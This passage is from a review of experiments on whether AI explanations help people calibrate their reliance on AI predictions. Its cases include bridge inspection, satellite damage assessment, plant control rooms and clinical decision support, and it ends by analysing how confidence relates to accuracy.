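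When the verdict was wrong, causal explanations misled people less than the other three kinds. Accuracy rose with causal explanations and fell with the others between stage 2, when people had seen only the verdict, and stage 5, when they had seen everything. This change in accuracy differed significantly between causal explanations and each of the other kinds: before-and-after (p = 0.008), extent (p = 0.035) and surroundings (p = 0.001).

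Much of the improvement came at stage 4, when the short texts appeared. One participant had switched from a correct answer to the AI's, then switched back after reading the AI's reasons: "disagree with the reasoning, but it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct".

Morrison and colleagues suggest that people naturally think in terms of causes and so notice when a causal argument fails. A causal argument also gives people more to check. If the bridge engineer reads that the pier cracked because the current washed soil from under one side, the engineer can check whether soil is missing there and whether its loss would crack the pier in that direction. If the explanation mentions only a crack that was absent from last year's photograph, the engineer can confirm little more than the crack.

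When the AI's verdict was correct, the four kinds of explanation did not have measurably different effects on people's accuracy after stage 2. Causal explanations may therefore have reduced over-reliance without making people reject correct verdicts, which would raise D.

But the advantage disappears when accuracy is compared with stage 1, before people had seen anything from the AI (p = 0.67). Perhaps more people in the causal group had accepted the AI's wrong verdict at stage 2, so they had more accuracy to regain. If so, the explanations helped people recover from the AI's influence but left them no better off than the other groups.

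Causal explanations did worse when the verdict was right but the location was completely wrong. Several people moved their pins away from the damage, and location accuracy fell while people's confidence rose strongly. The drop in accuracy was larger than with before-and-after or extent explanations (p = 0.019 for each), but the difference from explanations about the surroundings could be due to chance (p = 0.275).

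The drop came at stage 3, when people had seen the marks but none of the text, so the wording of the causal argument can't have caused it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people who argue from causes tend to mark the cause, such as floodwater, and that others then mistake the marked place for the damage. On a bridge, a mark over the fastest water could reasonably indicate what caused the scour, but divers who took it for the damage could inspect the wrong pier.

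It is hard to judge whether the rise in confidence was warranted. The AI assessed the level of damage correctly, but people became surer of its answer while looking at the wrong evidence for it. Morrison and colleagues point out that people could repeat this mistake with later images, where the same evidence might lead them to a wrong verdict. A developer who compared confidence only with the accuracy of the verdicts would miss this problem.

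In optional comments on this case, 15 of the 60 participants wrote that the AI had not marked anything meaningful, while eight wrote that it had reinforced their assessment or made them more confident. Participants tended to rate the AI's information as most helpful when both its verdict and the location it marked were right, which suggests that they could sense some of its errors.

### Easy images, hard images and small groups

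Morrison and colleagues could not show every kind of explanation with the same image, because the first group had not produced enough suitable examples. In the two cases that gave the main results, each kind had its own image:

| Kind of explanation | Image with the wrong verdict | Image with the wrong location |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Santa Rosa wildfire (one of the two easiest) | Hurricane Florence |
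| Before and after | Hurricane Florence, another scene | Mexico earthquake (one of the two hardest) |
| Extent | Midwest flood (one of the two hardest) | Midwest flood, another scene |
| Surroundings | Midwest flood, a third scene | Hurricane Michael |

Differences in image difficulty weaken both results. The labels "easiest" and "hardest" reflect how well the first 60 people assessed each image. The wildfire image showed a building burnt to the ground. People can see when the AI is wrong about such a building and reject its argument, whatever kind of argument it is. The extent explanation, by comparison, appeared with one of the hardest images.

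In the wrong-location case, none of the first 60 people had correctly marked the damage in the earthquake image. Accuracy may therefore have been too low to fall much further among participants who received the before-and-after explanation with that image, which would make causal explanations look worse by comparison.

Because the images differed, Morrison and colleagues compared changes between stages instead of final scores. This accounts for each group's starting score but not for how easily people could improve or get worse on a particular image.

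The groups were also small. In a group of 15, one person changing an answer moves accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, and if about half the group is right, the margin of error is roughly 25 points either way. The appendix lists 32 tests for differences between the four kinds of explanation. If those tests were independent and no real differences existed, about 27% of such experiments would produce at least one result as strong as the one for location (p = 0.01), but only 3% would produce one as strong as the result for wrong verdicts (p = 0.001). Chance is therefore a more serious concern for the location finding than for the finding about wrong verdicts, where the main concern is the easy wildfire image.

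A larger experiment could settle much of this by pairing every kind of explanation with every image, as Morrison and colleagues recommend. It could also vary the order of the formats. All participants saw marks before text, so the results can't show what effect the text would have had without the marks, or which format raises confidence more.

The participants were not experts, but this matters less for this task than it would for others because relief organisations already ask volunteers and paid online workers to find damaged buildings in satellite images. The results may still not apply to structural engineers, who might spot a faulty causal argument sooner or be more easily persuaded by one that resembles their own reasoning. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, doctors were especially easy to mislead when a wrong finding came with a clinically sound explanation.

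### Inspecting a simulated bridge

In a virtual reality inspection, researchers place the defects themselves and can count how many each person finds, whereas in a real inspection nobody may know about the defects everyone missed.

Pathak (2024), in *Evaluating Trust in AI-Assisted Bridge Inspection through VR*, used simulated maintenance tasks to examine people's trust in AI tools and whether AI-generated explanations help them make better decisions. Each participant worked under every condition (a within-subjects design), which controls for differences in how much people trust machines in general. The thesis's published summary doesn't report whether explanations improved decisions, so it provides no evidence for or against them.

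In *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems*, Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard had 28 people search a simulated bridge from a drone's viewpoint. Visual cues in different styles marked possible targets, sometimes wrongly. The presence of cues affected performance, but their style did not, even though people trusted some styles more than others. These cues were simpler than explanations because they showed where to look without giving reasons. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing a format by asking people which one they trust. With only 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in performance between styles.

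Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, studied why people miss defects. Participants inspected a simulated bridge by drone, either without AI or with an AI that was 80% accurate, while the researchers recorded biometric data and behaviour. Performance was related to vigilance, intensity of mental processing and eye movements, and the patterns associated with missed defects differed with and without the AI. Inspectors who have learned to scan well without AI may therefore need different scanning habits when they use it.

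In *Empirical investigation of biometric and behavioral indicators of human performance*, Dalilian (2024) also proposes a warning system that uses neural networks to predict when an inspector is about to miss a crack, based on electrical activity in the brain, eye movements and use of the drone's controls. The system could be useful where explanations fail, because an inspector whose attention has lapsed won't read an explanation carefully either. But the experiment compared AI assistance with no assistance, so it cannot show whether any explanation would have prevented the misses.

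*Immersive Bridge Inspection* describes a more recent simulation, a 2025 experiment that compared manual inspection with inspection aided by both virtual-reality cues and simulated AI prompts. With the aids, average detection time fell by 51% and accuracy improved by 38%, while participants reported a lighter mental workload. These figures are for the cues and prompts together, so the prompts may account for only part of the gains. The figures also don't include a separate result for wrong prompts, which an evaluator would need to calculate D.

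### Crack candidates without a verdict

Some designers try to avoid over-reliance by giving the AI less to decide. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* (Murata, Koizumi and colleagues, 2026) presents an application for concrete bridge decks in Japan, where inspectors examine road bridges closely by eye every five years. The application marks possible cracks with lines on a photograph, but doesn't estimate their width or rate the deck's condition. The inspector uses the lines to decide where to look, then examines the concrete, measures any cracks and makes the final assessment.

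Murata and colleagues reason that people searching a large surface for a long time get tired and miss things, while a cautious AI mostly errs by flagging harmless marks. They therefore trained their model to put much more weight on finding cracks than on leaving sound concrete unmarked. The software then removes any detected speck smaller than 4 mm² so that inspectors don't have to look at hundreds of them.

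On six test images, the application found 53% to 70% of the crack pixels that experts had marked, allowing a position error of 0.3 mm. Between 34% and 74% of the pixels it flagged as cracks were correct. It did worst on one of two images with efflorescence, a white salt deposit that can look like damage.

Murata and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the application rarely missed a continuous crack. This can be true even if it missed many pixels, because a crack drawn as a broken line still shows an inspector where to look. However, they based the conclusion partly on their own inspection of the images, and they don't report how many whole cracks the application found and missed, which would matter more to an inspector than the share of pixels.

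They also did not test the application with inspectors, leaving field trials for future work. The main uncertainty is how inspectors would treat concrete with no lines on it. An inspector who checks only the lines is assuming that unmarked concrete is undamaged, even though the application never indicates this. The framework might then reduce over-reliance when the application raises a false alarm but increase it when the application misses a crack. A trial would have to measure both effects, for example by including cracks that the application had failed to mark.

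### Trials with practising inspectors

Practising bridge inspectors have tried AI tools in the field, but these trials tested usability and did not measure whether explanations improved decisions. *Bridge Inspection Using Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Gabbard and Sarlo's headset application for New Mexico's transport department. The headset displays notes and measurements over the inspector's view of the bridge. To measure a crack, the inspector selects an area and the software calculates the width. The inspector can retake the photograph or type in a measurement made by hand.

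Five inspectors tried the application at a bridge in Socorro in August 2024, and three of them returned for a second trial in February 2025. The researchers watched them work and interviewed them. Responses were very positive, although some found the headset heavy. Gabbard and Sarlo could not compare the application's efficiency with that of a manual inspection because the inspectors had too little practice with augmented reality.

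The inspectors' preference for keeping some control agrees with the earlier *Human Computer Interaction Design for Assisted Bridge Inspections via Augmented Reality* (2024), which also included field trials with inspectors and found that users generally favoured methods that let them correct the software's measurements. Corrections are also evidence about reliance, since each one marks a prediction that an inspector did not accept as it stood. Comparing them with the true crack widths would show whether inspectors were correcting the right measurements.

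Some people who tried the New Mexico application had too much faith in automation. They thought having to select the cracked area was an unnecessary restriction, and expected the software to scan the whole bridge and highlight every defect as they walked past. They understood the restriction only after the team showed them that, without it, the software misidentified graffiti and patches of separating concrete as cracks. Seeing those failures seems to have corrected their expectations, though Gabbard and Sarlo did not measure trust before and after the demonstration.

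## Experiments on safety monitoring in plants and on building sites

An explanation that suits a bridge inspector may be no use to an operator in the control room of a chemical plant. The inspector examines one structure, reaches a decision and moves on. The operator watches readings from many sensors for a whole shift, has to notice the few that are abnormal, and might have only seconds to read an explanation.

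### Alarms every few seconds

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* that the two operators on duty had received 275 alarms in the previous 10.7 minutes, about one every 2.3 seconds. In the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, a text and heatmap together added about seven seconds to each decision, enough time for about three more alarms at the Milford Haven rate.

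Many alarms can go off at once because the parts of a plant are connected. If a pump weakens, a column may overheat and a tank may overfill, and each can set off its own alarm. Explaining every alarm separately would give operators more to read when they have the least time. A single explanation that grouped the alarms and identified the pump as the cause would be more useful.

Quiet periods cause a different problem. Suppose an AI system checks a plant 10,000 times, and a fault is developing during 10 of those checks:

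| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault (10 checks) | 9 | 1 |
| No fault (9,990 checks) | 100 | 9,890 |

The system is right 99% of the time, but only 9 of its 109 alarms are real. A system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare. An operator who has seen about 11 false alarms for every real one has good reason to doubt the next alarm.

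Whether to respond anyway depends on the costs. If q is the chance that an alarm is real, M the cost of ignoring a real fault and F the cost of responding to a false alarm, a response is worthwhile when

q × M > (1 − q) × F

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a control-room tool that uses a cost of about $1 million for a tank explosion. With q at 9/109, and assuming that a prompt response would prevent the explosion, responding would be worthwhile if a needless response cost less than about $90,000. Sending someone to look at the tank would cost far less than that, but shutting down the plant might cost more. Checking every alarm can therefore be the best policy even if many of the predictions are wrong.

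An explanation helps if it changes the operator's estimate of q enough to change the response. If it shows that the alarm is based on a single sensor and that nearby sensors give different readings, the operator may have that sensor checked before shutting anything down. But no explanation can help with the one fault that the system missed, because there was no alarm to explain.

These conditions favour explanations that operators can take in at a glance, with more detail available when they have time. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a 2022–2025 research project, reports similar preferences among power-plant operators. They wanted to open explanations on demand instead of having them always on screen, and they wanted the AI only to alert them, leaving the judgement to them. They rated feature importance, a ranking of the inputs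 by their influence on the prediction, as the most helpful explanation because it would show a field operator where to look. They also liked seeing which alarms belonged to the same anomaly because this saved them searching through the alarm list.

Operators in some plants have more time to think. In a pulp mill, the effects of an adjustment may take several hours to appear, so an operator can compare the current situation with past ones before acting. The guidebook recommends historical comparisons and what-if analysis mainly for non-urgent situations.

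### Feature importance in a copper plant and a pulp mill

The EXPLAIN Project also tested feature importance with 14 control-room operators in Sweden. Eight worked on flotation, which uses air bubbles to separate copper minerals from ground rock. Six worked on a digester, which cooks wood chips to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres. Digester operators try to keep the Kappa value, a measure of the remaining lignin, close to a target.

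A neural network predicted how each process would develop. A dashboard showed the prediction alongside the importance of each sensor, the sensors' past readings and the accuracy of earlier predictions. The researchers ran the sessions in a room away from the controls for safety.

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed the interviews. Most operators did not understand the importance display at first glance, but it led them to look at the high-ranking sensors first. Those who knew less about AI often thought an important input was a cause. Digester operators, for instance, were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Past values of a measurement often help predict its next value, but an operator looking for causes would find that explanation absurd.

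Some operators also mistook the ranges showing the accuracy of earlier forecasts for limits the process should stay within. Most thought the model adjusted the important inputs on its own to improve its results, and a few believed it could act directly on the process, perhaps because the plants' automatic controls do. An operator who thinks the system is already correcting a fault may wait instead of acting.

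Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough, and recommend considering explanations of causal effects and letting operators explore the data in their usual way. They also suggest that operators would trust explanations more if these featured the variables operators consider essential, even if the model gives weight to different ones. Such an explanation, like a heatmap trained on inspectors' gaze, could be more plausible but less faithful, and might hide the model's reliance on a broken sensor.

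In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the same operators by covering the forecast with a piece of paper and asking each operator to predict it from the explanations. Operators should have been able to do this if the explanations conveyed how the model worked.

Only four of the 13 operators in the reported counts relied on the explanations. The others read the sensors they normally use and predicted how the process would develop. All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed, partly because the dashboard left out sensors they usually consult.

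In such a test, an experienced operator may match the model's correct forecasts by predicting the process itself, without having learned anything about the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend using a balanced mix of right and wrong forecasts, because an operator who could predict the wrong ones would have shown some understanding of the model.

The two papers provide evidence about understanding and satisfaction, and about operators' opinions on what would make them trust the model. They did not measure confidence in particular forecasts or whether operators accepted wrong ones. Every operator saw the forecasting model together with its explanations, so the results cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model.

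### Past cases shown to pulp-mill operators

The project got a different idea from interviews and observations of ten operators at two Swedish mills. When a process drifted and the fix was not obvious, the operators looked back weeks, months or even a year for a similar situation and checked what had worked then.

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues built a display around this habit. The operator sets an acceptable range for Kappa, such as 27 to 32. The software finds the five most similar past situations in which Kappa stayed within that range, and the operator can plot the sensor readings from those situations against the current ones. An adjacent bar chart shows feature importance.

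The display labels these past situations counterfactuals, but the software does not search for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Each example has the advantage of showing a state the plant has actually reached. However, a past situation can differ from the present in many ways at once, and the display does not show which difference kept Kappa within range. Operators also wanted to know when each past case had occurred and what outside influences had affected it, so that they could judge whether it was similar to the present.

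Five operators from one mill tried the display in February 2024. Four said they understood the predictions best with both kinds of explanation together. When asked what helped them decide which adjustment to make, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both. In the interviews, some operators seemed to rely mainly on the comparison with past cases.

Some sensors in the prototype had the wrong names, which the researchers discovered too late to correct. They warned the operators and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. All five operators still rated their understanding of the feature importance chart six out of seven. They may well have understood how to read such a chart, but with the wrong names they could not have used it to diagnose a real fault.

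The evaluation measured understanding and preferences but did not test whether the display improved operators' adjustments or helped them reject a wrong forecast. It had no group that saw forecasts without explanations.

### Three operators on a press line

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared two versions of a maintenance system for a hydraulic press in car manufacturing. One showed only warnings and standard error codes, while the other also showed causes, cues about the system's confidence and recommended repairs. Three experienced operators used both versions on a simulated control panel, with four faults based on real data from the press.

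Apak recorded response time, decision accuracy, workload and reported trust, but the paper describes the results only in words, without numbers. With the plain version, operators spent more effort interpreting warnings, and their trust varied, so they sometimes followed the system and sometimes hesitated. With the explainable version, their trust was more balanced and they were more aware of the situation. A table lists workload as high with ordinary AI and low with explainable AI, but Apak presents it as a conceptual comparison, so those ratings are not measurements.

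Apak interprets the more balanced trust as better calibration, meaning that it more closely matched the system's reliability. To show this, the experiment would have needed to compare trust or acceptance when the system was right and when it was wrong. Steadier trust could also mean that operators had started to accept everything.

The explanation's effect cannot be isolated either. An operator who is told the cause of a fault and a recommended repair may decide faster because the system has supplied the answer. The operators also dealt with the same faults in both versions, so they could have remembered some answers the second time. Apak calls the study exploratory and recommends larger experiments with statistical tests.

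### Paper, screen and AI guidance in a control room

Larger experiments have used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people, most of them chemical engineering students, dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic control of nitrogen to a methanol tank failed and the pressure dropped. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed and participants had to switch to a slow backup. The third and hardest could overheat the reactor.

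Two of the four participant groups had paper instructions, one with colour-coded alarm priorities and one without. The third had the priorities and on-screen instructions, and the fourth had both plus an AI tool.

The AI tool combines a network of probabilities, based largely on the physics of the plant, with a program trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). For the first fault, it works as follows:

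1. It detects that the nitrogen flow is too low for a system in automatic mode, and infers that the control valve has failed.
2. It predicts the tank's condition minute by minute for the next ten minutes under different actions, and weighs the possible accidents by their cost.
3. It selects manual control with a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour.
4. The trained program narrows this to 5.6 cubic metres per hour. The tool uses that figure only if it lies within the range from step 3.
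5. The screen shows the operator the recommended actions, the fault and its possible consequences.

After each fault, participants rated how helpful the instructions had been. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

| Group | First fault | Second fault | Third fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, no alarm priorities | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| Paper, with priorities | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| Screen, with priorities | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
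| Screen and AI, with priorities | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

The AI group's ratings did not differ measurably from those of the group with only on-screen instructions. On the second fault, people with paper instructions and alarm priorities gave higher ratings than the AI group. They also gave higher ratings than people with paper instructions but no priorities, though this result is weak (p = 0.04) because it was one of nine comparisons.

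The question was about the written instructions, which people with an AI recommendation may have needed less, so a low rating from them is not a criticism of the AI. Amazu and colleagues also asked the AI group how much they trusted the recommendations and how well the tool explained them, but left the analysis for later work.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured performance in the same simulated plant. They compared 23 people who had only the standard procedures with 25 who also had the AI tool. People with the tool reacted faster and performed better on the first two faults, but not measurably better on the third. They also reported less frustration, which the researchers describe as a lower workload, although the overall workload score did not differ between the groups.

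The tool seems to have reduced people's awareness of what was happening in the plant. The researchers asked three questions during each fault, and people with the AI scored lower overall than those without it, perhaps because they followed its recommendations without working out the problem themselves. However, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally on a questionnaire after each fault, so people with the AI may not have noticed that they understood less.

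The lower scores may be partly due to differences in the questions. In the list Amazu and colleagues published, two of the three questions were different for people with the AI, who had to describe its suggestion. The third, about what would change in the plant after their intervention, was the same for everyone. People with the AI scored lower on that one too, so the different wording can't explain the whole result.

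In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 47 participants from the same project and found the opposite, that the AI tool increased awareness. The choice of measure may account for much of the disagreement, since the questionnaire and the live questions had already produced different results. The live questions seem the better guide for a safety engineer because they test what people know about the plant, not how aware they felt.

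Lower awareness may do little harm while the AI is right, but an operator who has lost track of the plant is less able to notice a wrong recommendation. The experiment did not test this directly. The researchers had designed the tool for these three faults, and they report no separate measure of whether people accepted bad advice. The third fault came closest to such a test, because the tool's first recommendation did not solve it and its next was to call a supervisor. It would have been useful to know how quickly people stopped relying on that first recommendation.

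These results also apply to the tool as a whole. People who used it received a diagnosis, a list of actions and an exact setting, any of which could have made them faster without an explanation. Separating the effects would require another group that received the same recommendations but was not told about the fault or its consequences.

### Earlier warnings and equally accurate diagnoses

In about 2014, Adhitya and colleagues tested simpler software that predicted which alarms would soon go off but gave no reasons. Their experiment therefore shows the effect a prediction can have without an explanation.

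Sixty-one chemical engineering students monitored a simulated distillation unit at a refinery. In each task, a fault set off a series of alarms, and the students had to identify the cause from a list. They did three tasks with the early warnings and three without, and the first task in each set was practice. A correct diagnosis scored 1, and a wrong answer that named a cause in the right part of the unit scored 0.5.

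| | With early warnings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Average score, everyone | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average score, best third | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average score, weakest third | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms, and participants reached a diagnosis 20 seconds sooner. Their diagnoses were no more accurate, and the slightly lower average score with warnings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). Adhitya and colleagues reason that participants received the same information, only sooner, and so reached the same conclusions.

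The drop among the weakest third is worrying because these tools are meant to help inexperienced operators most. With the warnings, a larger share of the sensor readings this group opened were relevant, but the group still often drew the wrong conclusions. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the researchers formed the thirds from participants' total scores. Everyone in the top third had scored at least 3.5 out of 4 and so had little room to do worse with the warnings, which meant any drop had to appear among the others.

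Over 77% of participants said the warnings were helpful. They may have meant the extra time, which was real, but a plant manager could easily take this rating as evidence of better diagnoses. After the tasks, fewer than 20% of responses expressed a lack of confidence in the diagnosis, although the average score was only about two-thirds of the maximum.

The experiment measured speed, accuracy and confidence, but every task contained a fault, so it could not measure whether people relied too much on false warnings. In a real plant, where conditions are normal most of the time, acting 20 seconds sooner on a false warning would not help.

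Abbas and colleagues describe a more successful experiment on nuclear control rooms, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal situation. It reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Unlike the early warnings, this system helped with the diagnosis itself.

### Transparency in a scaffolding safety tool

A construction experiment did separate the effect of transparency from that of automation. *Effects of Automation and Transparency on Human Psychophysiological States* (2024) tested a tool that assesses whether a scaffolding design is safe. The researchers varied how much of the assessment the tool automated and how much of its logic it showed, and assigned each participant to one of the four combinations. They measured trust, mental workload and situational awareness with questionnaires and electroencephalography (EEG), which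 records electrical activity in the brain.

The level of automation made no significant difference to any of these measures. Showing more of the tool's logic raised trust and improved ratings of its explainability, usability and overall quality. These benefits tended to be clearer when the tool automated less, possibly because people who do more of the assessment themselves have more use for the tool's reasoning.

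This experiment varied transparency independently of automation, so it gives better evidence than the plant studies that showing a system's reasoning can itself raise trust. But the ratings of the tool's performance were participants' opinions, and neither these nor the EEG recordings show whether participants caught more unsafe designs or accepted fewer wrong assessments.

Checking a scaffolding design is also more like a one-off inspection than monitoring. A designer can study the tool's reasoning before anyone climbs the scaffold, but a supervisor watching a live site would have to judge each alert while work continued. The alerts might also come with AI-written hazard descriptions, which were often wrong in tests on site photographs, and a supervisor who trusted them more would be less likely to catch the errors.

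## Whether higher confidence means better-calibrated reliance

A developer who adds an explanation to the bridge alert usually hopes to make the engineer more confident, and expects better decisions to follow. That expectation depends on three premises:

1. Explanations raise people's confidence in the AI's predictions.
2. They raise it more for right predictions than for wrong ones.
3. People act on that difference, accepting the predictions they feel surer of.

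If all three are true, explanations improve decisions. Researchers often test only whether confidence or trust goes up, since a single rating scale can measure that. But the argument depends mainly on the comparison between right and wrong predictions. Suppose an AI issues 100 alerts, 80 of which are right, and engineers rate their confidence in each one from 0 to 100. These figures are invented:

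| | Confidence in right alerts | Confidence in wrong alerts | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| Explanation X | 75 | 65 | 73 |
| Explanation Y | 75 | 50 | 70 |

Explanation X raises engineers' confidence by 15 points for right and wrong alerts alike, so they can't tell the two apart any better than before. Explanation Y widens the gap in confidence between right and wrong alerts from 10 points to 25, but a developer who looked only at average confidence would choose X. An explanation that only lowered confidence in wrong alerts would also widen the gap, so an explanation can help people judge predictions even if it lowers their average confidence.

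### Confidence does not always rise

The effect of explanations on confidence varies with the task and the explanation. Longer text raised confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, while charts did so on only one of Delaunay's two tasks. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, similarly suggests that explanations may increase trust in some contexts but not in all.

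People can also like explanations without becoming more confident. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared advice on nurses' rosters with and without explanations. Participants looked at the explanations and welcomed them, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But explanations did not measurably change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. A developer relying on the interviews would probably have expected a change in behaviour.

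### Right and wrong predictions can gain together

Early evidence that explanations persuade people even when the AI is wrong came from trust ratings. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead measured decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants, about 100 in each condition, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, about as often as people working alone, so participants had little to gain by accepting all its answers.

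The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and the model's confidence in it. On the beer reviews, this group was right 89% of the time, more often than the AI alone or people alone. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

The overall figures hid opposing effects on the beer reviews and law questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the law questions, the researchers had prepared a short argument for each answer the AI might recommend, so even a wrong recommendation came with a competent case for it. A false alarm can similarly come with a fluent summary.

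An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found the same pattern in lay people's confidence and accuracy. Nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The lay participants judged whether moles were cancerous, some with a language model's explanation of the AI's prediction.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that these explanations improved lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone. Participants often became more confident in their answers whether or not the AI was right.

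*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while acceptance of wrong advice rose only slightly. The gap between the two rates (D) grew from about 0.10 to 0.12, which is too small a change to show that judgement improved.

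The explanation format may affect which people wrong AI suggestions mislead. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* examined cases in which people's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. Across all explanation types, the AI misled 40.2% of people without AI experience and 32.3% of those with it. Text explanations misled the inexperienced group most often (73.3%), and bar charts misled the experienced group most often (59.0%). These figures are descriptive and were not tested statistically, so they are a better reason to run a new experiment than to choose a format.

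Professionals may over-rely on explained advice too. In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) studied 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision support. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, the practitioners confirmed or rejected prescriptions with the help of a mock-up that resembled their usual software. The mock-up gave right and wrong recommendations, either without an explanation or with one of four kinds: the reasons for that recommendation, a description of how the system works in general, similar cases, or a counterfactual.

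Participants found two of the four kinds of explanation easier to understand, but Naiseh and colleagues concluded that explanations in general can lead to over-reliance. Lu lists the measure of trust as self-reported, so the result may be a better guide to practitioners' attitudes than to how many wrong prescriptions they would approve. In interviews, practitioners' views of the explanations also depended on whether the design suited the constraints of their job.

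### How much an explanation can reveal

Even a perfect reader can use an explanation to judge a prediction only if explanations differ between right and wrong predictions. Suppose an engineer has nothing else to go on, and accepts a prediction with probability u when its explanation looks sound and v when it looks unsound. Then:

D = (u − v) × [P(sound | AI right) − P(sound | AI wrong)]

The first factor measures how strongly the engineer acts on the explanation. The second measures how much more often sound explanations accompany right predictions than wrong ones. If either factor is zero, D is zero.

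An AI might get 80 of 100 predictions right, while a separate program writes explanations that look sound 80% of the time, whether or not the prediction is right. An engineer who accepts only the predictions whose explanations look sound would accept 64 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Both rates are 80%, so D is 0 however carefully the engineer reads. If the explanations looked sound for 90% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones, the same engineer would accept 72 right and 6 wrong, and D would be 0.60, the same as for interface C.

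Developers who use one model to explain another therefore add a second source of error. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested how incorrect explanations affected 136 people identifying birds from photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation and answered again. One group read text explanations and another saw pictures of example birds. Every participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations.

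Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect explanations affected both how appropriately people relied on the AI and their joint accuracy with it. They also propose a measure, Deception of Reliance, that compares people's reliance on the AI when its explanation is incorrect and when it is correct. This is useful because the advice can be right even when the explanation is wrong. For example, an engineer who sees that an explanation is wrong about traffic damage to a bridge might also dismiss a correct alert.

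The formula applies to an engineer with no other information, but a real engineer may know that the sonar has been faulty since March. An explanation that names the sonar reading lets the engineer check it against that knowledge, a benefit the formula leaves out. Kayser and colleagues found that doctors with relevant knowledge of their own could still be misled when a sound explanation came with wrong advice.

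### How a wrong prediction gains confidence

People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* suggests that its participants treated explanations as reassurance rather than as evidence to evaluate. The paper compares this with research on "placebic" explanations, in which any justification raises trust regardless of its content. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, people in the *Nature Medicine* study often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. This may be because vague reasons give readers little to disagree with.

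Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers had altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. They counted helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The average participant made 0.60 helpful switches and 1.00 harmful ones.

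People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. People with either belief tended to make more harmful switches. Someone who thinks the AI shares the responsibility may put less effort into checking its answer. Among people with the same views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, which suggests that some used the explanations to catch errors.

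When these influences are combined, perceived transparency had almost the same association with helpful switches (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173). People who felt they understood the AI switched to its answer more often, whether the switch helped or harmed them, so that feeling did not help them choose when to switch.

Matschak and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that explanations can worsen decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about beliefs. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, and with 200 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not beliefs about the AI, which they measured after the task, so some participants may have held the AI responsible because they had already followed it.

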